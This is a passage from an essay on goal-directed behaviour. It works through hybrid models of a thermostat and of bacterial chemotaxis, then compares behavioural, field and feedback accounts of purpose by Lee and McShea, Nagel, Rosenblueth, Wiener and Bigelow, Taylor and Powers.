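dT/dt = 0.1(30 − T) with the heater on

dT/dt = 0.1(10 − T) with the heater off

These two equations are the flow map. The heater turns on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C, so the jump set contains the states "off, at 19 °C or below" and "on, at 21 °C or above". The jump map switches the mode and leaves the temperature unchanged.

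At 19 °C the room is 11 degrees short of 30 °C, and at 21 °C it is 9 degrees short. The shortfall shrinks exponentially, so heating takes ln(11/9)/0.1 = 2.0 minutes. Cooling takes just as long, because the room starts 11 degrees above the outside temperature and ends 9 degrees above it. A full cycle therefore takes about four minutes, and the average room temperature is 20 °C.

This thermostat stores only the thresholds 19 and 21 °C, so its set-point of about 20 °C is implicit and varies slightly with the outside temperature. Over a complete cycle the room's heat gains and losses must balance, so the average room temperature equals the outside temperature plus 20 degrees times the fraction of time the heater is on. When it is 5 °C outside, heating takes 4.1 minutes and cooling takes 1.3, so the average is 20.05 °C.

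The gap between the thresholds determines how often the heater switches. With thresholds at 19.9 and 20.1 °C, a gap of 0.2 degrees, each phase lasts about 12 seconds. With a gap of 0.02 degrees, each phase lasts just over one second. A narrower gap keeps the temperature steadier but makes the heater switch more often.

### Adding a timer

Frequent starts wear out some equipment, so suppose the heater must stay off for at least five minutes at a time. The state now includes a timer, which starts from zero when the heater turns off. The heater can turn on again only if the room is at 19 °C or below and the timer has reached five minutes.

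At 10 °C outside, the room cools from 21 to 19 °C in two minutes, but the timer blocks the heater for another three minutes. By then the temperature is 10 + 11e^(−0.5) = 16.7 °C. Heating back to 21 °C takes 3.9 minutes. The jump set requires both the threshold and timer conditions, so when they conflict, as here, the heater stays off until the timer expires.

| Outside temperature | Minimum time off | Minutes on | Minutes off | Range in the room | Average |
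|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | none | 2.0 | 2.0 | 19–21 °C | 20.0 °C |
| 10 °C | 5 minutes | 3.9 | 5.0 | 16.7–21 °C | 18.8 °C |
| 5 °C | 5 minutes | 9.5 | 5.0 | 14.7–21 °C | 18.1 °C |
| 17 °C | 5 minutes | 1.2 | 6.9 | 19–21 °C | 19.9 °C |

When the outside temperature is above about 15.9 °C, the timer has no effect because the room takes longer than five minutes to cool. An observer who recorded the room only on such mild days would conclude that the thermostat keeps it between 19 and 21 °C. In colder weather, the thermostat lets the room fall well below 19 °C, even though its thresholds are the same. If the thermostat's goal is a range of temperatures, the thresholds alone do not determine that range.

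### The bacterium's jumps are random

A bacterium tumbles at random moments, not at a fixed threshold. Singh and Hespanha describe models with random jumps of this kind in *Stochastic hybrid systems for studying biochemical processes*. The models replace the jump set with a rate λ, which may depend on the state, and the probability of a jump during a very short time dt is λ·dt. Between jumps the state flows as before. The framework can also include jumps at a threshold, so one model could contain both a thermostat's switching and a bacterium's tumbling.

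The bacterium has two modes, run and tumble, and the rest of its state consists of its position, direction and methylation level. The position changes only during a run, while the methylation level follows its equation in both modes. A run ends at a rate that rises with receptor activity. A tumble ends at a rate of about ten per second, and the jump back to running gives the cell a new random direction.

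Methylation could count as a series of jumps, since CheR and CheB add and remove whole methyl groups. Singh and Hespanha explain that modellers often use random jumps for slow reactions or scarce molecules, and smooth equations for fast reactions or plentiful molecules. A cell has thousands of receptors, so their average methylation level changes in steps too small to matter for most purposes.

A simpler model keeps only the memory. Franz, Xue and colleagues (2013), in *Travelling waves in hybrid chemotaxis models*, gave each simulated bacterium a stored value y that follows the attractant concentration S with a delay:

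dy/dt = (S − y)/t_a

Here t_a is the adaptation time. The difference u = S − y is positive when the concentration has been rising and returns to zero when it stays constant. It sets the turning rate by the formula

λ = λ₀(1 − u/(κ + |u|))

where λ₀ is the rate in constant surroundings and κ is now the size of u that counts as large. If λ₀ is 1 per second and u is a quarter of κ, the turning rate is 0.8 per second. If u is minus a quarter of κ, it is 1.2. A cell moving up a gradient therefore turns less often than one moving down, although it stores nothing except a delayed copy of the concentration.

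### Fixed, random and history-dependent waiting times

The thermostat's five-minute wait is fixed, so the controller needs a timer to measure it. A cell with a constant tumble rate needs no timer. If the rate is 1 per second, the probability that a run lasts longer than t seconds is e^(−t), which is 37 per cent for one second and 14 per cent for two. Of the runs that have already lasted one second, 37 per cent last at least one more second. The cell's chance of stopping does not depend on how long it has been running, so a model does not need to track that time.

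This exponential pattern is common in the motors that turn flagella, but not universal. *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, alternates between swimming forwards and backwards. *Enhanced Diffusive Spread of Run-Reversing Bacteria Due to Anisotropic Random Walks* reports that the intervals between its reversals follow a gamma distribution. Such a distribution can arise if several random steps must happen in sequence before the cell reverses. With two steps and an average run of one second, only 1.8 per cent of runs end within the first tenth of a second, compared with 9.5 per cent under the exponential pattern. More steps bring the interval closer to a fixed length, so a chain of random reactions can serve as a rough timer.

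When the intervals between reversals are gamma-distributed, the cell's present speed and direction are not enough to predict when it will reverse. A model must also include either the time since the last reversal or some hidden chemical stage that the cell has reached. The distribution alone does not show which mechanism produced the intervals.

Past concentrations affect *E. coli*'s behavior through its methylation level, so a model that includes that level needs no separate record of them. Belloni's *Hereditary Stochastic Hybrid Systems* instead lets the rates depend on the history itself. Its framework includes earlier models as special cases. One of these, by Wolfgang Alt, has a tumble rate that depends on the attractant and the time since the run began, and its run lengths are not exponentially distributed.

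Belloni reports a better fit to experimental data than existing models, which is some evidence that history matters in ways those models omit. But a model that contains others as special cases can nearly always fit at least as well, because it is more flexible. A stronger test would be to fit the models to one set of swimming tracks and compare their predictions on another.

### How random tumbles produce a steady climb

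Consider a cell that can swim only up or down a gradient, at 20 micrometres per second. Belloni gives a typical range of 16 to 30. The cell tumbles at a rate of 0.8 per second while going up and 1.2 per second while going down. Each tumble is instantaneous and leaves the cell facing up or down with equal probability.

Half of all tumbles do not change the direction. The cell therefore switches from up to down at 0.4 per second and from down to up at 0.6 per second. If p is the long-run fraction of time it spends going up, switches in the two directions must balance:

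0.4p = 0.6(1 − p)

This gives p = 0.6, so the cell swims up 60 per cent of the time and down 40 per cent. Its average upward speed is 20 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 4 micrometres per second, a fifth of its swimming speed.

Chance still matters a great deal over short periods. After one minute the average cell has climbed 240 micrometres, but the standard deviation is about 210, and roughly one cell in eight is below where it started. After ten minutes the average is 2,400 micrometres and the standard deviation is about 680, so very few cells are below where they started.

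Real *E. coli* hardly shorten their downward runs. If the downward rate is 1.0 instead of 1.2, the cell spends 56 per cent of its time going up and the drift falls to 2.2 micrometres per second, a little over half of what it was.

Reversing at every tumble would not change the cells' average drift up the gradient, because both switching rates would double. But the cells would spread out less, because each would swim in one direction for a shorter time. After a minute, the standard deviation of their positions would be about 150 micrometres instead of 210.

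### What counts as reaching the goal

In hybrid models, a thermostat succeeds when its state converges to a set of states. Goebel and colleagues call a set stable if every solution that starts close enough to it stays close. The set is asymptotically stable if such solutions also converge to it. The starting states from which solutions converge to the set form its basin of attraction.

For the thermostat without a timer, the relevant set consists of all states with a temperature between 19 and 21 °C, whether the heater is on or off. A room at 15 °C enters it after 3.1 minutes of heating. With the outside temperature at 10 °C, the room reaches the set from any initial temperature and never leaves. The temperature does not converge, because it keeps rising and falling. With the five-minute timer, the room settles into a wider cycle between 16.7 and 21 °C.

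The asymptotically stable set depends on the outside temperature. If it is −5 °C outside, the heater can bring the room only to 15 °C, and the room stays there with the heater running. That state is asymptotically stable too, even though it is six degrees below the threshold at which the heater would switch off.

A bacterium near a peak of attractant does not settle into any bounded region. By chance it can always make a few long runs in the wrong direction. What can settle is the probability of finding it at each distance from the peak. Suppose the tumble rates are 0.8 per second towards the peak and 1.2 away from it, on both sides. In the long run, equal numbers of cells must cross any point in each direction, so at every distance the densities of cells moving outwards and inwards are equal. Call this density p. Outward-moving cells turn back at 0.6 per second, and inward-moving cells turn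 outwards at 0.4 per second, so with x as the distance from the peak

20 dp/dx = −0.6p + 0.4p = −0.2p

The density therefore falls off as e^(−x/100), where x is the distance from the peak in micrometres. In the long run, 63 per cent of the cells are within 100 micrometres of the peak, and more than 99 per cent are within 500. This distribution is called stationary because it stays the same while individual cells keep moving. The example assumes that cells respond immediately to a change of direction. A real cell may take about a second to detect that it has passed the peak, and it can swim 20 micrometres in that time.

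Once cells have reached this distribution, half of those at any distance from the peak are moving towards it and half away, so their average velocity is zero and the drift of 4 micrometres per second does not apply. *The Bacterial Chemotactic Response Reflects a Compromise* similarly points out that the average velocity the physicist Pierre-Gilles de Gennes derived from the bacterium's response, in a well-known calculation, holds only at early times. A full assessment of chemotaxis also has to consider the steady state, because a cell that climbs quickly may not be good at staying near the peak.

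In the example, cells that reverse at every tumble climb at the same average speed as cells that tumble normally, but their density falls off as e^(−x/50), so they gather twice as closely around the peak. The two strategies would be equally good on average if the bacterium's goal were to reach the peak quickly, but reversing would be better if the goal were to stay close to it.

### Models of other swimmers and of robots

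The marine bacterium *Vibrio alginolyticus* swims forwards, reverses, and then makes a sharp turn called a flick before swimming forwards again. Norris (2013), in *Exploring the optimality of various bacterial motility strategies*, compared this pattern with the run and tumble of *E. coli* in stochastic hybrid models, using data on bacteria swimming in tiny fluid channels. The *E. coli* model is ergodic, which means that its long-run distribution describes both the share of a population found in each place at one moment and the share of time a single cell spends there if followed for long enough.

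Norris analysed the strategies through their stationary distributions and suggested why each might suit a particular environment. The models show how a strategy would distribute cells in a given environment, but confirming this evolutionary hypothesis would also require evidence that such a distribution led to more offspring. *The effect of reversals for a stochastic source-seeking process* (Norris, Menolascina and colleagues, 2014) later showed that a variety of modelled strategies converge to stationary distributions, and measured differences in their long-run performance.

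These calculations assume that the bacteria do not change the gradient, but in the simulations by Franz and colleagues they eat the attractant. The simulations start with 10,000 cells at one end of a long, narrow tube. A band of bacteria then travels along the tube towards food it has not yet eaten, so the cells have no fixed peak to settle around. When the model includes growth and death, the band moves at a constant average speed of about half a cell's swimming speed. Without them, cells fall behind and the band gradually slows down. So the population's continued advance depends on reproduction as well as on how the cells steer.

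The same strategies interest engineers because a robot that compares successive measurements can search for a chemical's source without knowing its own position. This would be useful under water or in caves, where satellite navigation does not work. Norris proposed using the results to design groups of very simple robots for finding sources and monitoring the environment.

More recent work extends the approach to other organisms. Giusti (2023), in *Modelling and Control of Spatial Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems*, recorded protozoa and microscopic algae in darkness and under light, and used the recordings to build stochastic models of their movement. The aim was to steer populations of microorganisms with light. A person would choose where the organisms should gather, and the organisms' responses to light would carry them there.

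Giusti also designed rules by which robots arrange themselves in triangular or square grids, and proved for a similar, widely used rule that the resulting grid is locally stable, meaning that every sufficiently small disturbance dies away. Engineers had tested many such rules only in simulations and experiments, which cannot cover every disturbance.

One of Giusti's definitions fits robots better than bacteria. A group aggregates if the distance between any two members eventually stays below some fixed limit. In the example of the attractant peak, no such limit exists. At any moment, about 67 cells in a population of 10,000 are more than 500 micrometres from the peak, and a few are much further away. By this definition the bacteria never aggregate, although almost anyone looking at them would say they had gathered around the food.

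### Convergence without a controller

The bouncing ball meets the same standard as the thermostat. If it keeps half its speed at each bounce, each peak is a quarter as high as the one before, and the ball comes to rest on the floor from any starting height. A ball that starts near rest also stays near rest. The resting state is therefore asymptotically stable, and its basin of attraction includes every height and speed. Yet the ball has no sensor and nothing that could correct an error.

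A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl converges in the same way. Random motion can also produce a stationary distribution without any steering. Small grains in water sink while the water molecules jostle them, and they end up most concentrated near the bottom, with a concentration that declines exponentially with height. Their distribution has the same shape as that of the bacteria around the peak.

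The definitions of a stable set and a stationary distribution refer only to where a system goes and how likely it is to be there, so they apply equally to a thermostat, a bacterium, a marble and a grain of sediment. Anyone who thinks only some of these pursue goals must add a condition, either on how the system responds to disturbances or on what causes its behaviour.

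## The view that a goal is a pattern of behaviour

On the behavioural view, anything that shows both persistence and plasticity has a goal, whatever it is made of and however it works inside. Persistence is the tendency to return to a path towards a goal after a disturbance, and plasticity is the ability to find such a path from many starting points. Many philosophers associate these two features with goals. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, illustrate them with a homing torpedo that steers towards the sound of a ship. If a passing pod of whales draws the torpedo off course, it turns back once the whales have gone, and it finds the ship whether it started from the south or from the west.

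The view fits the way people attribute goals in practice. Biologists do not yet know the neural mechanism that brings a sea turtle back to the beach where it hatched, but they can tell that it is heading there from what it does after a current has carried it away. Very different mechanisms can also serve the same goal. A mammal uses its brain to get away from an irritant, while the single-celled organism *Stentor roeseli* responds to persistent irritation with several kinds of avoidance in a non-random order. If having a goal required a particular mechanism, it would be hard to explain why avoidance describes both so well.

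The behavioural view does not count everything as goal-directed. McShea and Babcock (2024) point out in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* that a thrown ball does not return to its original path after a gust of wind, and that an old mechanical watch that has fallen behind stays behind, whereas a modern watch that receives the time from a phone corrects itself.

### Sommerhoff, Braithwaite and Nagel

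Suppose a chicken pecks at a grain, and beside it a mechanical dummy in feathers makes exactly the same peck. If someone then moves the grain, only the chicken adjusts its next peck to follow it. Gerd Sommerhoff based his 1950 account on this flexibility, arguing that a goal-directed system must be able to modify its behaviour to suit its target. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Braithwaite distinguished goal-directed behaviour by its plasticity, meaning movement towards the goal under a variety of circumstances. On both accounts, a single movement cannot establish that a system has a goal, because that depends on what the system would have done if circumstances had been different.

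Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had already proposed that negative feedback inside the system explains goal-directed behaviour. Ernest Nagel combined the two approaches. He kept persistence and plasticity but required the system to have several parts that compensate for one another. When a disturbance changes one part, others must respond in a way that restores progress towards the goal. When the ship turns, for example, its sound reaches the torpedo from a different angle, and the parts that connect the microphone to the rudder then turn the torpedo to follow.

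Nagel and Sommerhoff both required the response to be independent, in some sense, of the condition that prompts it. Nagel wanted this requirement to exclude the ball in the bowl, which returns to the bottom from any point on the side. Given gravity and the shape of the bowl, the ball's distance from the bottom fixes the force that pulls it back. A thermostat meets the requirement because a room temperature of 18 °C does not fix in the same way whether the heater is on. With different wiring, the heater could be off. *E. coli* also meets it. In the mutant without CheB that Neumann and colleagues studied, the receptors already carry nearly all the methyl groups they can hold, so a large dose of attractant lowers their activity and no further methylation restores it. The disturbance can occur without the compensation, so the two are separate processes.

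However, a thermostat obeys natural laws as strictly as a ball does. Given the thermostat's actual wiring, the heater has to come on at 18 °C. If we can imagine different wiring, we can also imagine a different bowl. A ball on an upturned bowl rolls away from the centre, just as a thermostat with reversed connections drives the temperature away from 20 °C. Nagel's test gives the answer he wanted only if we treat the bowl's shape as fixed and the wiring as changeable.

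A better defence of Nagel is that the thermostat system has a separate part that makes the correction, which an engineer can disconnect. Cutting the wire to the heater stops the correction without changing the open window or the cold air. The ball and bowl have no such part. This difference is real, but it concerns how the two systems work inside, so anyone who relies on it has accepted that behaviour alone does not establish a goal.

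### Two measurements

Lee and McShea put the search for a definition aside and asked how persistent and how plastic particular systems are. They define persistence as

P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R)

where N is the total number of moves, G is the number that bring the system closer to the goal, and R is the proportion that would do so by chance. On a line without boundaries R is 0.5, so the formula reduces to 2G/N − 1. A system that always moves towards the goal scores 1, and one that moves at random scores 0 on average. Near an edge R changes, because some moves are impossible. In one kind of corner every available move leads towards the goal, so R is 1 and persistence has no defined value.

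For plasticity, earlier philosophers had asked simply whether a system reaches the goal from various starting points. Lee and McShea found this too easy to satisfy. On an unbounded line or plane, even a random walker eventually reaches any given point. They therefore plot the length of the path against the starting distance, fit a straight line with slope S, and define plasticity as

Q = 1/S

A system that heads straight for the goal has a slope of 1 and a plasticity of 1. If each extra centimetre of starting distance adds two centimetres to the path, plasticity is 0.5.

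They applied both measures to recordings of *E. coli* in a narrow channel between two reservoirs, one of which contained methylaspartate, an attractant that the bacteria cannot use as food. The attractant formed a steady gradient along the channel. A camera followed the cells, and Lee and McShea noted each cell's position along the channel every half second, discarding tracks shorter than two seconds. They then divided the channel into bands and calculated persistence for each.

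Away from the two ends of the channel, 52 per cent of about 234,000 moves were towards the attractant, which gives a persistence of 0.04. The bias was small, but more than half of the moves went up the gradient in each of the nine middle bands on each of the three days of recording. Persistence was about zero at the rich end and 0.16 at the poor end, and Lee and McShea attribute both values to tracks that the edges of the image cut short.

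To quantify plasticity, they drew an imaginary goal line across the channel and measured the paths of cells that reached it. With the line at position 300 on their scale, the slope was 1.40 and plasticity was 0.714. With the line at position 100, where the attractant was more concentrated, the slope was 1.99 and plasticity was 0.502.

The second subject was a person searching for a hidden heat source by touch. The source lay under a metal plate marked with a grid of 17 by 9 points, about 2.5 centimetres apart. In each of 40 trials, with the source in different places, the person slid one finger along the grid lines from the centre until reaching the source. At distances between one and two grid units from the source, 89 of 136 moves (65 per cent) were in the right direction. Chance would have produced 38 per cent, so persistence was (0.65 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38) = 0.44.

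Persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 over distances of up to 12 units. It was higher within about 10 centimetres of the source, where the person could usually feel the warmth. Further out it still tended to be above zero, probably because the person could see the edges of the plate and moved away from them to explore new ground. The paths were long, with a slope of 5.67 and a plasticity of 0.176.

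The figures do not show that the bacterium is four times as plastic as the person, and Lee and McShea decline to compare the two. They argue that goal-directedness, like fitness, depends on both the organism and its environment, and here both were different. The calculations differed too. On the grid, even a perfect searcher would need seven steps to reach a source three units across and four up, although the straight-line distance is five.

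### How far to trust the numbers

The idealized swimmer that spends 60 per cent of its time going up the gradient has a persistence of 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, five times what Lee and McShea measured for bacteria. If it hardly shortens its downward runs, it spends about 56 per cent of its time going up and scores 2 × 5/9 − 1, or about 0.11. Real cells also swim across the channel, and the strength of their response depends on the gradient, so a lower score is unsurprising.

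The idealized swimmer advances 4 micrometres for every 20 it swims, so each extra micrometre of starting distance adds an average of 5 micrometres to its path. This slope of 5 gives a plasticity of 0.2, the same as its persistence. The two measures agree for any swimmer that moves along a line with constant speed and constant bias, if we use average path lengths.

By this reasoning, cells with a persistence of 0.04 should have a slope of about 25. Lee and McShea obtained slopes of 1.4 and 2.0. Some of the gap arises because they used medians, which a few very long paths affect less than they affect an average. But they also counted only cells that reached the goal line while the camera was still following them. They acknowledge that this favours short paths, but see no reason to expect a systematic error in the slope. It does seem to cause one, because a cell that takes a long detour is more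 likely to disappear from the recording, especially if it starts far from the line, and losing such cells flattens the slope. Lee and McShea report no control that applies the same analysis to cells swimming without any attractant, which would show how much of the 0.714 comes from steering.

This weakens one of their conclusions. They infer that persistence and plasticity are partly independent because the bacterium scored low on persistence and high on plasticity, while the person did the reverse. But the bacterium's high plasticity may largely result from how the tracks were selected, and the contrast depends on comparing species, which they warn against. Their thought experiment is more convincing. In it, one person makes many tiny zigzags, nearly all of which bring him slightly closer to his goal. Another mostly wanders but occasionally dashes a long way straight towards hers. The first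 person is more persistent and the second more plastic, which is possible because their moves differ in length.

### Direction from the surroundings

Daniel McShea, with the philosopher Gunnar Babcock, has also proposed field theory to explain how systems achieve persistence and plasticity. In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, Babcock and McShea (2023) argue that a goal-directed entity moves inside a field, a larger physical structure that influences it wherever it goes. For the sea turtle, this is the Earth's magnetic field. Dung beetles use the Milky Way to roll their balls of dung away from the pile in a straight line, and they lose their way when experimenters fit them with small shields that hide the sky. For *E. coli*, the field is the chemical gradient, which influences the cell's next run wherever a tumble leaves it.

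Field theory removes the old worry that goal-directed behaviour requires a future event to cause a present one. The gradient already extends from the food to the cell, so it can affect the cell before the cell reaches the food.

Babcock and McShea go further and claim that "it is always and only the field that directs". They agree that a beetle needs eyes, nerves and muscles, but none of these contains information about where the dung pile is. In *Agency as Internal Control*, they consider a beetle whose brain holds a complete programme of footsteps leading away from the pile. One knock could put such a beetle on the wrong course for good, whereas a beetle that keeps checking the sky can recover.

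Experiments on chemotaxis show that a gradient is not enough to guide a cell. A mutant without CheY cannot tumble, so it cannot climb the gradient that guides a normal cell. Babcock and McShea can accept this, since they hold that a field is necessary but not sufficient for goal-directedness, and note that most things in the Milky Way do not steer by it. But the proteins inside the cell also determine which way it moves along the gradient. If attractant activated CheA in *E. coli* instead of inactivating it, and the rest of the pathway stayed the same, the cell would tumble more as conditions improved and would tend to move down the gradient.

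Adaptation is even harder to attribute to the surroundings, because receptor activity returns to its set-point even in a uniform solution, which has no gradient. Similarly, the air in a room affects the thermostat's sensor, but nothing in the air sets the target at 20 °C. A field theorist can reply that a field only has to lie outside the thing it guides, and that this thing can be part of an organism. Gradients of signalling molecules within an embryo, for example, guide its individual cells. Each receptor in *E. coli* is likewise surrounded by a cell-wide supply of CheR and CheB. This reply is consistent, but it places the source of direction inside the bacterium, which brings field theory much closer to Nagel's view.

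The philosopher Fermín Fulda understands agency as the capacity of a whole organism to respond to affordances, a term from ecological psychology for what an environment offers a particular organism. A sugar gradient, for example, offers a bacterium a way to reach food. In his view, this capacity does not require cognition and varies along a continuum from single cells to human beings. He regards bacteria as more than automata because they are adaptive agents, though not cognitive ones.

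Fulda's account can exclude the ball, because the bottom of a bowl offers a ball no opportunity. But to justify that verdict we need to know what is good or bad for the organism, as well as how it behaves. The bacteria in the methylaspartate gradient climbed towards a chemical they could not eat, and we cannot tell from their movements whether it offered them anything. Some biologists have a more basic objection. They argue that a capacity for goal-directed behaviour itself needs an evolutionary explanation, and that calling a bacterium an agent generates no testable predictions. With numerical measures, researchers can at least test how changing the gradient affects persistence, which partly answers the objection.

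### Goals that do not exist or cannot be reached

In 1959, Israel Scheffler objected to theories that explain purpose by feedback. People have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone, but an object that does not exist cannot send a signal to anyone looking for it. These examples are just as much a problem for a measure of behaviour, because no step takes a knight closer to a Grail that does not exist, so G is undefined.

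Simple controllers cause less difficulty here. Suppose a lump of sugar has dissolved completely and left a gradient. A bacterium that climbs the gradient will not find the lump, but we can take its goal to be the highest concentration, which does exist. There is no such substitute for the knight's goal. McShea and Babcock suggest that wants may be fields in the brain, larger than the motor centres they guide. That might explain why the knight keeps riding, but it places his goal where an observer of his route cannot see it. Lee and McShea concede that their measures would be difficult to apply to internal goals.

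Douglas Ehring raised a related problem for Nagel in 1984. Nagel held that a goal-directed system must be able to adjust its parts into some combination that achieves the goal. Someone trying to square the circle with ruler and compasses plainly has a goal but lacks this ability, because the construction is provably impossible.

A thermostat is in a milder version of the same position when its heater runs continuously in a severe frost but the room stays at 15 °C. A defender of Nagel can reply that the thermostat would reach its usual range in warmer weather, so its goal lies within its capacity under other conditions. This reply works for the thermostat but not for the person with the ruler and compasses, because no change in conditions would help them. It seems that only a system that can represent an outcome, in words or otherwise, can aim at one that is impossible under any circumstances.

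### Choosing the goal first

An investigator must know what the goal is before counting moves towards it. Lee and McShea say so, and they do not offer their measures as a way of identifying goal-directed systems. The two goal lines in the bacterial experiment were arbitrary. A cell that crosses position 300 may continue up the gradient, and nobody supposes that it was trying to reach that position.

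A thermostat's persistence can depend heavily on which goal is chosen. Lee and McShea allow movement through a range of temperatures to count in the same way as movement through space. The earlier heater has thresholds at 19 and 21 °C, and in this example it is 10 °C outside. If the goal is the range between the thresholds, a room at 15 °C warms steadily towards it and has a persistence of 1. If the goal is exactly 20 °C, the temperature of a room already within the range moves towards the goal for 0.95 minutes of each two-minute phase and away from it for 1.05 minutes. Its persistence is then about −0.05, which Lee and McShea would interpret as no better than random.

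Bacteria that have already gathered around a peak of attractant present the same difficulty. In an idealized population that has settled, as many cells swim towards the peak as away from it, so their persistence is zero, even though they would scatter without their biased tumbling. Persistence measures progress towards a goal and can miss the activity that keeps a system near it.

An experimenter can rule out some candidate goals by intervening. In the channel, the cells moved towards the attractant and also towards everything else at that end. Moving the attractant to the other end would distinguish these candidates, just as moving the grain distinguishes the chicken from the dummy. The test works only for things an experimenter can separate, and someone still has to propose the candidates.

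### The ball in the bowl and the appeal to degrees

A marble released on the side of a bowl of syrup slides straight to the bottom, so every move brings it closer. If a random move would bring it closer half the time, the marble's persistence is 1. Its path is as long as its starting distance, so its plasticity is also 1. It outscores *E. coli* on both measures. In a dry bowl with little friction, the marble swings back and forth and spends about as much time moving away from the bottom as towards it, so its persistence falls to nearly zero.

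The first of these results depends on the choice of R. Lee and McShea correct for forces unrelated to the goal, and they say the investigator's interests determine which forces those are. If we count the slope as the goal's influence, R is 0.5 and the marble scores 1. If we count it as part of the terrain, R becomes 1, because any marble would slide down whether or not it had a goal, and persistence is undefined. The formula therefore cannot settle whether the marble has a goal, because the investigator has to take a position on that to use it.

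McShea and Babcock reply that the marble does have a goal, to a very small degree. They say the same of a rock falling down a well and, more readily, of a hurricane, which restores its structure after disturbances. Some continuity of this kind is attractive because living cells arose from chemical systems that were not alive. Anyone who confines goals to living things has to explain why goals appeared at that point. If goal-directedness comes in degrees, researchers can instead ask how it increased as those systems became cells.

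Accepting this reply means no longer expecting persistence and plasticity to separate controllers from everything else. Lee and McShea allow that someone may find a threshold of persistence above which a system counts as goal-directed. This is unlikely, because any threshold low enough to include *E. coli*, whose persistence is 0.04, also includes the marble in syrup.

It also requires a new way to measure degree, because the marble's scores are perfect and McShea and Babcock want to rank it last. They rank systems by how many levels of structure they have, one inside another, and how many such hierarchies operate in parallel. The marble has no relevant levels inside it. The bacterium has a few, and some of its parts control others, such as the flagella. The dung beetle has many more, including separate systems for steering, detecting smells and regulating its body. This order matches most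 people's intuitions, but it depends on internal organization, so two things that moved in exactly the same way in all circumstances could differ in how goal-directed they are, which the behavioural view was meant to rule out.

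## The view that a goal is a reference value in a feedback loop

On the feedback view, an electronic thermostat's goal is its reference value, such as 20 °C, and a marble in a bowl has no goal because it has no reference value. The view began with Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering says this work led to the short essay on purpose that Wiener and Bigelow wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth.

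### Purpose as feedback from the goal

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) define behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. They then narrow the definition in steps, so each kind of behaviour in the table is a subdivision of the one above it.

| Kind of behaviour | What it requires | Example | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | The object supplies the energy for what it does | A homing torpedo | A thrown object |
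| Purposeful | An observer can interpret it as directed to a goal | A homing torpedo | A roulette wheel |
| Feedback, or "teleological" | Signals from the goal modify the behaviour while it is under way | An amoeba following a source | A snake striking at a frog |
| Predictive | The object anticipates the goal's path | A cat chasing a mouse | An amoeba following a source |

Rosenblueth and colleagues define a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A clock serves its designer's purpose, but its movement has no such final condition. A snake's strike is purposeful, although it is too fast for the snake to correct on the way. They nevertheless write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because some signal from the goal must direct it at some time, which for the snake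 is before it moves.

Under this classification, the thermostat and *E. coli* both show feedback behaviour without prediction. The marble does not meet the first criterion because it supplies no energy of its own.

Rosenblueth and colleagues also used feedback to interpret a symptom of damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. Patients' hands are steady at rest, but when they lift a glass of water to their mouths, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. Similarly, a machine that steers towards a moving light may overshoot, turn back too sharply and overshoot again by more. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement. The comparison supports the idea that people use feedback to carry out their purposes, but it doesn't show that a purpose consists in feedback, since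 the patient still intends to drink when the feedback goes wrong.

### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought these definitions included far too much. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor 1950), he pointed out that under these definitions a motionless object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. He also noted that "correlation" is never defined. In the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship, which is true of almost any final condition. A clock that happened to break down at midnight on 1 January would have reached a goal, and so would a roulette wheel weighted to stop at the same number every time. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify a machine's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

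Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, replied that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in the essay. They accepted the weighted wheel and a compass needle as purposeful, although neither supplies its own energy, and so lost their reason for excluding the marble. They also described a car following a man along a road to run him down. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes the passage in which they ask what important difference it makes to the analysis whether a person or a mechanism is driving.

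Taylor's broken clock is a good objection to their definition of purposeful behaviour, but it does not affect the narrower class that involves feedback. If somebody had moved the clock's hands forward an hour beforehand, it would have stopped at one o'clock, because nothing in it corrects for the change. The pursuing car does correct for changes, since it turns when the man turns.

The thermostat raises a different problem. A frog or a light can send signals to whatever is pursuing it, but when a thermostat is set to 20 °C and the room is at 18 °C, there is no room air at 20 °C to send a signal. The sensor receives heat from air at 18 °C, and the thermostat needs something else to compare that temperature with.

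### A goal inside the controller

William Powers, who developed perceptual control theory, placed the goal inside the controller. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), he argued that psychologists had misread the engineers' diagrams. In the standard diagram, an arrow labelled "input" enters the loop where the controller calculates the error. This arrow is the reference signal, but psychologists took it for a stimulus. The user of a machine sets the reference signal from outside, while in an organism internal processes set it. "Another name for a natural reference signal is purpose," Powers wrote.

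Powers illustrated this with a common laboratory task in which a person uses a control to keep a moving cursor next to a mark on a screen. The experimenter calls the cursor's distance from the mark the error. But the person could just as easily keep the cursor a fixed distance above the mark, and the experimenter could change where the person keeps it only by persuading them to aim elsewhere.

His mathematics shows why such a system controls what it senses and not what it does. Let q be the quantity that the system senses, q* its value without any disturbance, and d the change that a disturbance would cause if the system did nothing. Suppose that for each unit by which q departs from q*, the system's action pushes q back by G units. Then

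q − q* = d − G(q − q*)

and therefore

q − q* = d/(1 + G)

In Powers's experiments, G was typically at least 30. With G at 30, a disturbance that would otherwise have moved the cursor 31 millimetres moved it only one, because the person moved their hand as needed to cancel the rest.

Powers applied the same reasoning to a rat that receives one food pellet for every n presses of a lever. A rat that keeps its supply at two pellets a minute will press 20 times a minute if n is 10, and 40 times if n is 20. If the experimenter adds 1.5 free pellets a minute, the rat needs only 5 presses a minute when n is 10. If the experimenter adds two, it stops pressing. Powers reports that animals press faster when each pellet requires more presses, and stop when they receive enough free food. On his view, the rat's goal is to get food at a certain rate, and pressing is only the means.

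### The test for the controlled variable

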